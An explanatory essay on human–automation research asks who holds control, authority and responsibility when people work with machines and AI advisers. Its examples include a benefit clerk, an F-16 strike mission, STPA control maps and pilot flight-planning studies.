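# When treating human and AI as one system hides who is in control

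## What it means to treat human and machine as one system

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that an analyst treats as one unit pursuing goals and judges by what they achieve together. A pilot and an autopilot can form one, and so can the people and equipment in a power station's control room. The term comes from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of research on people working with machines. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods started the field in the early 1980s.

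Treating human and machine as one system is a good way to judge whether the work went well. Accident investigators and regulators often ask instead who made the decision that mattered and whether that person could have decided otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether the joint view helps to answer these questions. The disagreement goes back to an older practice that Hollnagel and Woods wanted to replace.

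### Dividing the work

That practice starts from a division of labour. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) gave the classic statement of it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The ten psychologists were advising the US board planning future air traffic control, and they wanted general grounds for giving a task to a person or to a machine. They sketched four possible futures, from fully automatic control with no operators to human controllers who still did most of the critical work with help from better displays and computers.

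To choose among these, they compared the abilities of people and machines. They concluded that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly or forcefully, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation) and doing many things at once. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that later researchers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Engineers call the general method function allocation.

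Fitts and colleagues cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and several of the list's entries on human strengths are now out of date. They also saw a problem that comparing abilities would not solve. A person watching automatic equipment can take over in an emergency only if they have already been following the traffic for some time, but people with little to do grow bored and inattentive. They suggested that machines should instead monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

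In the 1951 text, the psychologists headed this discussion "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines". The word "responsibility" can mislead a modern reader, because they mostly used it to mean who performs a task. The list does not cover the separate matter of who must answer for the result.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels of automation describe who picks the action in a single task and who can stop it. At the lowest level the person does everything. Above that, the computer offers options, and higher still it suggests one. At level five it carries out its selection if the person approves. At level six it tells the person in time to stop the action, and otherwise goes ahead. At the highest level it selects and acts, and its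 program determines whether the person is told.

The step from approval at level five to veto at level six matters a good deal, because if the person does nothing, the action is blocked at level five and goes ahead at level six. But a person at level five may have an hour and the full file, or only eight seconds and a coloured light, because the level describes the formal arrangement and doesn't specify how much time or information the person gets.

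Researchers still use function allocation. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) adapts it to groups of people and autonomous agents, and draws on a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who see the method as a way to explore trade-offs between alternative allocations. Even in this version, the method has to cover ethics and cooperation as well as "who does what".

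### Changing the unit

Hollnagel came to the problem through nuclear power. Sanderson (2017) recounts in *Understanding cognitive work* that, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, he and colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark were trying to make sense of event reports, interviews and simulator recordings from reactor operators. They needed a common framework for such different kinds of evidence.

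In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying man-machine systems as cognitive systems instead of breaking them down on mechanical principles. They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. An operator works with a mental model of the machine, and the machine embodies an image of the operator, for example in the knowledge an operator needs to read its displays. The designer has to make that image fit the real user, and an engineer can't check the fit by examining the machine alone.

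The field's name has since caused some confusion. In a post quoted in *engineering cognitive systems* (2017), Hollnagel pointed out that the name can mean either systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems, including joint ones. Under the second reading, engineers design the combination of person and machine.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods explained that the combination of human and machine deserves its own assessment because its performance depends critically on how designers configure its parts. He drew on mathematical models of an automatic detector followed by a human decision maker. In those models, the result depended mainly on how readily the detector raised an alarm, how much other work the person had and how the person monitored. The pair could perform better or worse than the machine alone.

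Separate tests of a detector and its operator can fail to predict how well the two perform together. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 readings, of which 10 indicate a real fault. It catches all 10 and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others, or about 500. The detector looks sensitive on a test bench, but only about one in 51 of the alarms the operator receives is real. The pair does very well if the operator has time to check every alarm, but a busy operator learns to silence the alarm, and the pair then misses faults that the detector caught.

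In the same year as Hollnagel and Woods's proposal, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator, whom designers traditionally leave responsible for abnormal conditions. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, went further and argued that lists dividing tasks between people and machines cannot bring progress at all. They argued that automation transforms the work and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. A better question for designers is how to make people and machines "get along together".

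This trade may make sense for a designer, but an investigator should notice what is lost, because the question Dekker and Woods gave up is close to the one she has to answer.

### One signature, several kinds of charge

Everyday talk of "being in charge" runs together several things that an investigator needs to keep apart:

- Control is the ability to bring about, change or stop an outcome on purpose.
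- Authority is the recognised right to decide or to overrule, whether or not the means to use it exist.
- Responsibility is being the one who must answer for the outcome.
- Influence is how far the outcome would have differed had this party acted differently, whether or not on purpose.
- Nominal control is authority held by someone who lacks the knowledge, time or means to use it.

Suppose a computer in a housing-benefit office scores each application and marks everything under 60 points for refusal. A clerk must sign each refusal before it goes out, and the office rules allow her to overrule the computer. She sees the score but not the figures behind it. She has about two minutes for each case, and an override needs a supervisor's countersignature, so she signs.

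She has the authority under the rules. She is also responsible, because her name is on the letter and she will have to explain it if the applicant appeals. But her control is only nominal. Although she can hold back any letter, she cannot tell which refusals are wrong, so she cannot deliberately prevent a wrong one. The manager who chose the figure of 60 can raise or lower the number of refusals at will, though he signs nothing and never meets an applicant.

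Suppose also that a colleague mistyped this applicant's income, and the correct figure would have raised the score above 60. The colleague then had a decisive influence on the refusal but exercised no control over it, because they didn't know about the mistake. The clerk also had influence, in the sense that the letter would not have been sent if she had declined to sign it.

If she is now given the full file, half an hour and a telephone, she has a fair chance of catching the typing error and stopping the refusal, even though the rules have not changed and the office is still at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Woods raised this problem in 1985, when he asked whether people who are responsible for a machine adviser's solutions, and may override them in principle, can do so in practice.

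### In charge, or co-agents

In his 1985 article, Woods keeps the person and the machine distinct within the joint system. He contrasts two ideas of a good consultant. In the first, the consultant is an expert who takes over a problem that its owner cannot solve. In the second, which he favours, the consultant is a source of information for the person solving it. "The human problem solver is in charge," he writes, and the consultant works more like a member of staff.

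In the article, this sentence sets a standard for design. Woods does not report that people usually are in charge, and he argues that one way of building expert systems leaves the machine in control of the interaction. An analyst who adopts his terms can therefore ask whether a particular person is in charge, and may find that they are not. But an inspector who mistakes the standard for a fact will assume that the human in a joint system is in charge, see the clerk's signature, and look no further.

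Twenty years later the wording had shifted. Hollnagel and Woods set out the theory in two books, both titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*, which Bade (2008) reviewed together in *Cognitive systems*. In the 2005 volume they characterise a joint system by "co-agency" rather than interaction, focusing on how person and machine act together on the work instead of how they exchange signals across an interface. Their definition, as Sanderson reports it, also includes more members, since a cognitive system can form a joint system with other cognitive systems, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. The office's 60-point rule could thus be part of the system. Bade adds that the approach covers whole organisations, and machines working with other machines. The system's boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis.

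The starkest line is in the 2006 volume, where "the opposition, separation, and substitution of people and machines disappears". In context, Hollnagel and Woods are attacking designers who treat a machine as a replacement part for a person, and they count Fitts-style lists and levels of automation among the failed attempts. They are describing how to study and design work, not claiming that nobody in particular decides anything.

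Still, an analyst who uses the term co-agency is more likely to ask about the whole system, such as how it coordinates its work or copes with surprises. In this usage, "control" often means the joint system's control over a process. The clerk, the score and the countersignature rule together process claims. If they do so quickly and with few errors, an analyst could report that without asking whether the clerk was able to stop a wrong refusal.

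The books leave room to ask who is in control, and in places Hollnagel and Woods come close to asking it themselves. Woods's "First Law of Cooperative Systems" holds that it is not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all, which presupposes that one can tell the parties apart. In another passage that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods argue that a designer who gives people a short menu of options forces them to behave like automata, and that the system then serves the designer's purposes instead of the operator's. This implies that control lies with the designer, who may have left the project years ago.

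### What remains in dispute

Defenders of the joint view hold that only studying the human and machine together shows how control works in practice. If the clerk is interviewed alone, she may sincerely say that she decides. If the scoring program is tested alone, it may be right 95 times in 100. Neither the interview nor the test would show that nobody in the office can catch the other five errors. Sanderson argues more generally that people, their tools and the world they work on are too closely linked for anyone to study each separately and then combine the results.

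The 2005 volume also describes how a person can lose control while keeping her job. Some tools amplify what an operator can do, while others interpret the process for her. With the second kind, she comes to deal mainly with the tool's picture of the process, and her knowledge becomes as shallow as the display. Hollnagel and Woods expect more sophisticated computers to push people towards this kind of dependence. If they are right, the clerk's weak position comes from how she and the program fit together, and it will not appear in her job description or the program's test results.

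Defenders of the one-system view have another reason to distrust the search for a single decider. Hollnagel told a NATO conference in August 1983 that "human error" does not refer to something observable in the way that decision making does. An investigator who insists on one culprit may well blame whoever touched the controls last, and the clerk is easy to identify because her name is on the letter.

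Critics can reply that "the team decided" ends an inquiry just as early, when the applicant still wants to know who can change the answer. The manager can point to the clerk's signature, the clerk to the score, and the software's supplier to the threshold that the manager chose. The analyst, who draws the system's boundary, may also leave the manager outside it, so that his threshold looks like a fixed condition of the work. Sheridan remarked in 2004 that nobody had yet defined cooperation between people and machines in terms that people can use.

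What the joint view implies about control depends on how strongly one takes the claim that the parts are inseparable. Sanderson's wording rules out studying the parts one by one and then adding up the results. It leaves open whether an analyst who has studied them working together can tell which party could have deliberately changed a given outcome. If she can, the joint view is a way of gathering evidence about control, and the critics' complaint is mainly about people who stop before working this out. If this is impossible in some systems, "the joint system" may be the most accurate answer to who was in control, and whoever assigns responsibility will need another basis.

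## Naming the decision and mapping who steers it

An analyst cannot tell which party could have changed an outcome until she specifies the outcome. The question "Who controls housing-benefit claims?" has no good answer, because the clerk, the manager and the scoring program each control part of the work. She is more likely to be able to answer "Who could have prevented the refusal of this applicant's claim on 3 March?"

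It helps to name the decision by its effect. Calling it "the refusal" leaves open who decided, whereas "the clerk's decision to sign" assumes that the clerk did. The EU's Court of Justice similarly looked beyond the lender's final step in its SCHUFA ruling, treating a credit score as a decision in its own right where a lender relied heavily on it.

Next she lists the points at which the refusal could have gone otherwise, and who or what acts at each. Six points will do for most decisions:

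- Setting the goal: the manager wants to clear the backlog of claims by summer.
- Setting thresholds: the manager picks 60 points as the pass mark.
- Generating options: the program marks the application for refusal, and the clerk's screen lets her sign or request an override, but not put a question to the applicant.
- Choosing: the clerk signs.
- Carrying out: the mailing system sends the letter.
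- Stopping: the clerk can hold the letter until it goes out, and an appeals officer can reverse the refusal later.

The first three are usually upstream decisions, which come before the moment of action and determine much of what follows. The manager may have made his decisions months earlier, and nobody in the office thinks of them as part of this applicant's case.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on how much authority an AI holds inside a computer system, defines a decision point by the options available, the information at hand and the criterion for judging the result. The decider is whatever uses that information to pick an option, whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent. The paper treats who may change the decider as a separate question, and it also records when each choice becomes fixed.

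The paper uses engineering criteria, such as how fast a computer responds, but the scheme also works for an office. The clerk has two options and one piece of information, the score. The manager may change the rule, but if he set the threshold in January, the clerk could not change it in March.

Who made the decision can differ between two people who went through the same procedure. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) examines hiring in which an AI ranks the applicants and a selection meeting works from the ranking. The people at the meeting exercise real judgement, but only over candidates whom the AI ranked high enough. The rest drop out without any human seeing them. If a rejected candidate asks who turned her down, the answer depends on whether the AI ranked her high enough for the meeting to consider her.

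### A bombing mission through cloud

Armed forces write down their procedures, so they are a good place to study upstream decisions. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) follows NATO's procedure for choosing and attacking targets from start to finish. Ekelhof drew on interviews and informal conversations with over fifty practitioners, including targeting specialists, intelligence officers, commanders and legal advisers. She also took part in targeting courses and observed exercises. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, she worked through one routine mission.

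An F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud, using bombs that steer themselves by GPS. The pilot is in the aircraft and presses the release switch, so someone looking for an example of a human in control of a weapon might well choose this one.

By the time the pilot is briefed, other people have made most of the choices. NATO's governing council has approved broad sets of targets and set limits on the campaign. A joint force commander has turned this guidance into military objectives. Intelligence staff and targeting specialists have studied how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on one another, which can take many months, and have proposed specific targets. Staff have then checked the intelligence behind each target and whether attacking it would serve the objectives and comply with the law. Advisers and representatives of the services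 have discussed the candidates at a board, where the commander has approved, rejected or suspended each one. Specialists have worked out which weapon to use and estimated the harm to civilians. Finally, the commander has confirmed the target and assigned it to an air unit.

The pilot gets the results in a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the recommended bombs, the aim point, the weather forecast and an estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The flight then has six phases, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

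In the find phase, the pilot follows coordinates already in the system to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. In the fix phase, the crew is meant to positively identify the target with the aircraft's sensors, but in this weather the pilot typically doesn't see it and relies on the aircraft's systems and on checks that others made before take-off. The track phase takes almost no work because the target is a building. Law and the risk to civilians normally come up in the target phase, but the staff have already dealt with both, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact. Because the expected harm is low, commanders may let the pilot strike without calling in for approval.

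In the engage phase, a computer suggests the best moment for release and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then guides itself to the coordinates. To assess the strike, the pilot reports whatever was visible, which may be so little that others have to gather more evidence. The pilot does not collect intelligence on the target or analyse the law in any of these six phases.

The pilot can presumably decline to press the switch, so the bombing depends on the pilot as the refusal letter depended on the clerk. But suppose the compound's use has changed since the commander approved it. Ekelhof notes that this can happen quickly. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, and a week later they may have left and local people moved back in. A pilot could not see this through cloud. The pilot has considerable control over whether the aircraft is in the right place when the bomb drops, but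 close to nominal control over the question of whether this compound should be bombed.

Ekelhof put the mission together as an illustration, relying mostly on interviews for the cockpit part because little has been published about it. It is good evidence of how practitioners understand the work to be organised, but it can't show whether the people who checked a given target did so carefully. She also chose conditions that leave the pilot very little to decide. In an unplanned attack, the pilot may play a very different part in complying with the law, although commanders may pass on so little information that the pilot doesn't know what kind of target it is.

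Ekelhof concludes that the use of force is under "distributed control", meaning that many individuals, and sometimes technologies, exercise control at different phases. States still dispute which phase a human must control. She would ask how the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions, and thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control. Her account is useful to an investigator because she names a council, a commander or a group of specialists at each phase. Without those names, the investigator would learn only that the pilot did not decide everything.

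Software already does some of the upstream work. Ekelhof mentions one program that estimates harm to civilians and another that calculates how effective a weapon will be. She expects more influence from programs that choose which data an analyst sees, or that label an object as a weapon or a person as hostile. She thinks these could shape the outcome as much as automating the weapon's release, and possibly more. So a map of a strike needs to include software at the point where options arise, even if that software never fires a weapon.

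### Carrying out a task and governing it

The pilot carries out the strike but governs little of it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026), a theoretical paper, draws this distinction for people who work with generative AI over long periods. "Execution locus" refers to who performs an operation such as searching, drafting or calculating, while "cognitive governance" refers to who actually sets the goal and the criteria, picks the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement.

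Either the human or the AI can do most of the work while the other steers it. A researcher may let an AI find the sources, run the numbers and write the draft, while she decides what the question is, what counts as evidence and when the work is done. She has delegated nearly all the execution and kept the governance. Another researcher may do most of the typing and reading himself, but adopt the AI's framing of the problem, its criteria and its suggestion for what to do next. In both cases, counting the steps each performed would give the wrong impression of who steered.

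A record of the steps may not help either. Ru points out that the sequence "AI generates, person reads, submits" fits a person who judges the text by her own standards and equally one who accepts the standards that came with it. An investigator therefore has to find out where the standards came from. Ru suggests looking for notes, sketches or early hypotheses from before she started using the AI, as evidence of ideas she already had. This material could also show whether she had her own standards.

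Ru offers the framework as a set of propositions for others to test, and it concerns one person's thinking at a time. Nobody has yet shown that measuring governance predicts later performance better than measuring how much someone uses AI. An investigator can use the distinction anyway, since she only needs to separately record two things that people tend to record as one.

On the six-point list, carrying out the decision is execution, while setting goals and thresholds is governance. Stopping is also governance, as long as the person decides for herself when to stop. Choosing is harder to classify. The benefit clerk officially makes the final judgement, but the manager set the criterion she applies, and she can't examine the score she applies it to.

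Companies that develop AI face the same question when they let AI agents run research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for what such companies should disclose, separates "direction-setting", choosing research questions and experiments, from "authorization", deciding whether to go ahead. A company could require human approval for every large training run and still let agents choose what to investigate. The person approving the runs would then decide on each proposal without knowing which ones the agents had left out.

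### Two ways of drawing the map

A list is enough for a benefit office. With more parties, or with events that unfold in seconds, an analyst needs a diagram.

One kind comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding how a system could cause harm. It builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission, and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a control structure, and after that looks for unsafe commands and the reasons someone or something might give them.

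The map is a control structure made of loops, each with a controller and a process it controls. The controller sends commands down to the process and receives feedback back up. Every controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls, and it acts on those beliefs even when they are wrong. A pilot who believes the aircraft is descending when it is climbing will give a command suited to a descent. Controllers can be people or machines, and most are themselves under another controller. An aircraft's automation, for instance, commands the physical systems and takes commands from the crew.

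The handbook uses vertical position to represent both control and authority, so an investigator can't tell from a party's place in the diagram whether its control is more than nominal. She has to look at the feedback to find out. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the information arrives.

The handbook derives the necessary feedback from each party's duties. In its example of an airliner's wheel brakes, a computer pulses the brakes in a skid and can apply them automatically on landing. The crew decide when and how to brake, and they must switch the computer off and brake by hand if it malfunctions. To do this they have to know about the malfunction, so the designer has to give them some sign of it. An investigator can use the same reasoning in reverse to conclude that a crew given no such sign could not fulfil their duty to step in.

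To apply the method to the benefit office, suppose the office also has a telephone helpline and the manager receives a monthly count of refusals.

| Party | Can command | Hears | Would also need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The threshold | Number of refusals each month | How many refusals were wrong |
| Scoring program | The mark for refusal | The income on file | Whether the income on file is correct |
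| Clerk | A signature, or a request for an override | The score | The figures behind the score, and any errors in them |
| Supervisor | Approval of an override | The clerk's request | The applicant's side of the story |
| Helpline staff | Nothing | Complaints from applicants about wrong figures | Which letters have yet to go out |

Only the helpline staff hear that somebody mistyped an income, and they can't hold a letter. Everyone who can affect the refusal acts without this information. The handbook lists both faults among those that may become obvious as soon as someone draws the diagram: parties giving commands without the feedback to choose well, and parties receiving feedback they can't act on. The table also points to a remedy, a way for the helpline to put a letter on hold. The investigator can now ask who had the power to set that up and whether they knew it was missing.

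Gaps in a map can be findings. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI company from published safety frameworks, regulation and other public documents, using a method related to STPA and designed for early plans. They found four control actions with no named party to carry them out, including pausing or restricting an AI system. The documents specified four safeguards that enforce rules, such as limits on which commands an AI agent may run, but did not specify who writes the rules. They also gave one party the authority to widen the use of a system but gave nobody the authority to narrow it.

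Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly. They add that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources. That is a weakness if someone uses such a map to prove who had control. It matters less if they use it to find questions for the company, because the company can answer by naming the person.

A control structure is also static, so it doesn't show the order of events. STPA covers timing in the next stage, when the analyst considers commands that come too late or last too long. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), these timing problems are likely to be particularly hard to overcome where an AI acts much faster than the people controlling it.

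An analyst can study a particular episode with the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson (2020) designed in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* to record how control passes between people and machines over time. The analyst first lists the processes and parties involved, then sorts what the parties do into six levels. The top level is recognising what kind of situation this is. Below it, in order, are the goals, the trade-offs between them, general plans, the details of carrying out a plan, and physical objects and actions. Finally, she draws a "Score", which looks like sheet music with six lines. Time runs from left to right, and she marks each point at which someone perceives something, decides or acts.

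The first example is an air traffic controller clearing an aircraft to land. She reads its position and call sign off the radar, a perception on the bottom line, and concludes that it is ready to land, a decision on the top line. She checks the wind against the plan and reports it to the pilot. Then she looks along the runway, sees that it is empty and gives the clearance. Nearly all the information reaches her as raw facts about objects, which she interprets herself.

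In the second example, a design for managing drones over a city, the operator looks at a map coloured by congestion and sets a limit. The automation then decides which drones may not take off. In the Score, the operator perceives and acts on the line for trade-offs, while the machine handles individual flights. She can overrule it drone by drone, but she would then be controlling single flights directly. An analyst can use the Score to see what each party decided, at what level, and where there are gaps, as when an operator has to decide about congestion but can only give orders to one drone at a time.

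The framework doesn't assume that the human is in charge. When a ground proximity warning orders a pilot to "pull up", the pilot has no real alternative but to obey, so Lundberg and Johansson treat the machine as the controller and the pilot as the controlled for that moment. They still accept Hollnagel and Woods's view that only the joint system as a whole can explain performance. Their notation adds the places where the parts meet, so an analyst can study the whole and still say which part did what.

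Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how much work the framework takes, and nobody had yet used it through a complete design project. They expect long episodes with many parties to need software support. An investigator would do better to use an STPA diagram to find a missing link in an organisation, and a Score to study a few minutes in a control room. A Score of the F-16 mission would show that the pilot made none of the decisions about goals and trade-offs, which came long before take-off.

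### Where to draw the boundary

Both diagrams depend on whom the analyst includes, and in the joint view that choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. Harris recounts that Hollnagel pictured the system around an airliner as the layers of an onion, any of which can serve as the boundary. The *STPA Handbook* gives designers a firmer rule, which is to include the parts they have some control over. For a nuclear power station, the boundary would therefore include a release of radioactive material but not the wind.

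An investigator can adapt this rule by including every choice that someone could have made differently, if a different choice would have changed the outcome. The threshold of 60 belongs inside the boundary because the manager could have picked another number.

Too narrow a boundary leaves out the people who made the upstream decisions. Suppose the F-16's bomb destroys the wrong building because a planner copied a coordinate incorrectly. An inquiry that covers only the pilot, the aircraft and the bomb will find that the pilot released at the right moment and that the bomb hit the coordinates it was given. It will either find no fault or blame the pilot for not noticing the error. An inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes that covered only the cockpit would likewise leave out the engineers who let software push the nose down.

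In a finished report, this error often shows in the grammar. The threshold or the target list appears in the background chapter, in a sentence such as "the threshold had been set at 60", which omits who set it. The findings begin when the operator becomes involved, and most of the recommendations are then for her, such as more training or greater vigilance.

A report that draws the system's boundary too wide includes everyone without identifying who controls what. It may conclude that "the human-AI team failed to detect the error" or that "the process did not provide sufficient assurance". Every important sentence has a group or an abstraction as its subject, and the recommendations, such as better communication between departments, are addressed to no one. A reader who wanted the threshold changed would not know whom to ask.

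Some organisations really are like this, so a wide report is not always lazy. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability weakens when many roles, teams and levels of management share it, until nobody can identify one actor who must answer for the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar problem in how the EU's AI Act divides duties among companies. Responsibility, control and knowledge end up with different participants, none of whom has a complete view of the risks.

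The problem can also occur within systems made of several AI agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns tasks to other agents. The assigning agent has formal authority over the others but sees little of their reasoning, while each of them controls its own task but lacks the wider context.

An investigator can find out whether control was spread out or one person had it all along by trying to fill in the map. For each point, she needs to know who acted, what they could command and what they knew. If she can fill all of this in and no single party could have prevented the outcome on purpose, she can conclude that control was spread out. She can then say which two or three parties could have prevented it together, and who decided to divide the work that way. If she can't fill in the rows, she doesn't yet know who had control.

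## Watching people work with machine advisers

Analysts usually map a decision using rulebooks, job descriptions and interviews, but people often work differently from what these sources describe. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of research on accidents in complex workplaces, points out that job descriptions rarely explain how to trade one goal against another, such as speed against safety. Interviews may miss these trade-offs too, because experienced staff often make them without consciously deciding to.

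One example is a nuclear power plant that the researcher Hirschhorn studied. Its managers told staff after the Three Mile Island accident to follow every written procedure word for word. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another, and the official way of changing them was slow. The staff developed a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". A map based on the plant's rules would show the people who wrote the procedures controlling every job and leave out the choices that workers made on the spot.

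An analyst therefore has to watch the work before she relies on the map. Where a person works with a machine adviser, she should note four things:

- Who asks the questions. In the benefit office, does the clerk ever look for information herself, or does she only read what the screen displays?
- Who frames the problem. "Is this score below 60?" is a different problem from "Is this family entitled to help with the rent?"
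- Who may change course, for instance by putting a case aside to telephone the applicant.
- What happens when the advice is wrong. A clerk who agrees with correct advice looks the same whether or not she is checking it, so the analyst needs to see some cases where the advice is bad.

### A consultant that runs the conversation

In his 1985 article, Woods examined a hypothetical expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists to a problem such as choosing a drug for an infection. He left readers to judge how closely real systems of the time resembled it.

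A session begins when the user starts the program, which determines what data it needs and prompts the user for them. The user finds the data and types them in. The program then gives a solution, or several with a likelihood beside each. The user may be able to request an explanation, which is usually a justification for the answer. Finally, the user acts on the solution or overrides it.

The designers of such a system concentrate on getting the program to produce correct answers, and leave the user to fetch data, filter out bad answers and act on the good ones. Woods writes that the designers are in effect using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment. He concludes that the machine controls the interaction, although the human is responsible for the outcome.

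Filtering is harder than it sounds. Suppose the program gave one diagnosis a score of 0.8 and another 0.4. Because of how these systems calculated their scores, this often meant only that the first diagnosis ranked above the second, but a doctor could easily think the first was twice as likely. She would also have to decide what to do if the less likely disease was more dangerous, and the program didn't help her with that.

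Some designers noticed that users were reluctant to accept the machine's answers and treated this as a problem with the users. Woods quotes one proposal to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. A control diagram would show this as an arrow from the doctor to the program. An analyst who watched a few sessions and tried changing what the doctor typed would discover that these entries had no effect.

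Woods compared this arrangement with Alty and Coombs's study of people who went to a university's computing advisers for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for specific information, thought about it and gave a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often only the immediate one, and the user's underlying difficulty remained. In the better meetings, the adviser and the user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. The advisers in the unsatisfactory meetings behaved much like the hypothetical program, so the trouble doesn't come only from using a machine.

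### The double bind

The user of Woods's consultant can officially override it, but in practice she can only accept or reject a finished answer, often without the means to tell whether it is right. Woods called the resulting danger a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person answers for the outcome but cannot in practice overrule the machine. He expected some people to always reject the machine's answer, finding or inventing reasons to distrust it. He expected others to leave every decision to the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

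He illustrated the problem with an engineer's account of software for laying out integrated circuits. The designer had to either let the program do all the work or do it all himself. If he used the program, it might leave five wires unconnected. To fix them, he would have to rethink the whole layout from the beginning, because he wouldn't know why the program had placed the other parts where it did.

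People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. With a machine adviser, authority can in practice pass to the machine while the user remains responsible. Woods and colleagues identify three ways the user can then be found at fault afterwards. She may reject advice that turns out to be correct, follow advice that turns out to be wrong, or rightly distrust the advice but fail to solve the problem herself. The third would apply to the benefit clerk if she held back a doubtful refusal, spent an hour on the file and still missed the typing error.

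Woods and colleagues cite the aviation researcher Billings, whose first principles of automation include that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. They say the research on organisations that separate responsibility from authority is limited but consistently finds that these organisations cope poorly with surprises their routines do not cover.

Treating the user and the program as one system helped Woods expose the double bind. He asked how well the two did together, which led him to look at what the user could contribute, and he found that it was very little. If he had taken "the system" to mean only the program, and success to mean that its answers were usually correct, a user who wouldn't accept them would have been simply an obstacle. His finding let him say which of the two controlled the interaction, so in this case the joint view did not prevent him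 from telling them apart.

### When the case leaves the expected path

Woods based his argument on an analysis of a design, and he acknowledged that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to troubleshoot equipment. In this kind of arrangement, the program runs a question-and-answer dialogue and the technician supplies the data. If he also makes his own diagnosis, he does so separately, and the program doesn't use it.

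In Woods and colleagues' summary, the arrangement was very brittle, meaning that it failed when a case departed from what the designers had planned for. The complications included new situations, special conditions, mistakes in following the program's instructions and bugs in the program. To recover, somebody has to notice that the session has gone wrong. A technician who is actively working out the fault has a better chance of noticing than one who passively fetches readings, because he may realise that the program's latest question makes no sense for the machine in front of him.

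These observations support Woods's analysis, though Woods helped to write both papers. Similar problems occur without a computer. In studies of simulated and real emergencies at nuclear plants, some operators kept following paper instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. Managers who punish both kinds of mistake put operators in the same double bind as the user of the expert system.

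Woods and colleagues also describe an experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes with a bare list of steps than with instructions that related each step to the circuit's structure and function. This suggests that people are less able to carry out even good advice when an adviser gives only the next step.

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulation of airline flight planning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, to reroute flights around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning tool, trained them to use it and gave everyone the same four cases.

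The first group drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. The second group could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third group had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case. Every pilot could look at the same weather data and was free to choose any route, so all three groups had the same formal authority.

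The third case tested the pilots with bad advice. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had to get past scattered thunderstorms, some far too high to fly over. The computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, which could well grow and merge. A western route was safer, and the pilots in the third group could find it by drawing it themselves or by allowing some light turbulence and rain in the computer's route.

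| Number of pilots, out of 10 | Drew routes only | Could ask for a route | Received a suggestion at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: took the computer's reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: explored more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third case: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A difference of one against four in groups of ten is weak evidence by itself. If the design had no effect and five of these 20 pilots were going to choose the bad route anyway, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The pilots' actions and comments while planning are more informative, because Layton and colleagues asked them to think aloud.

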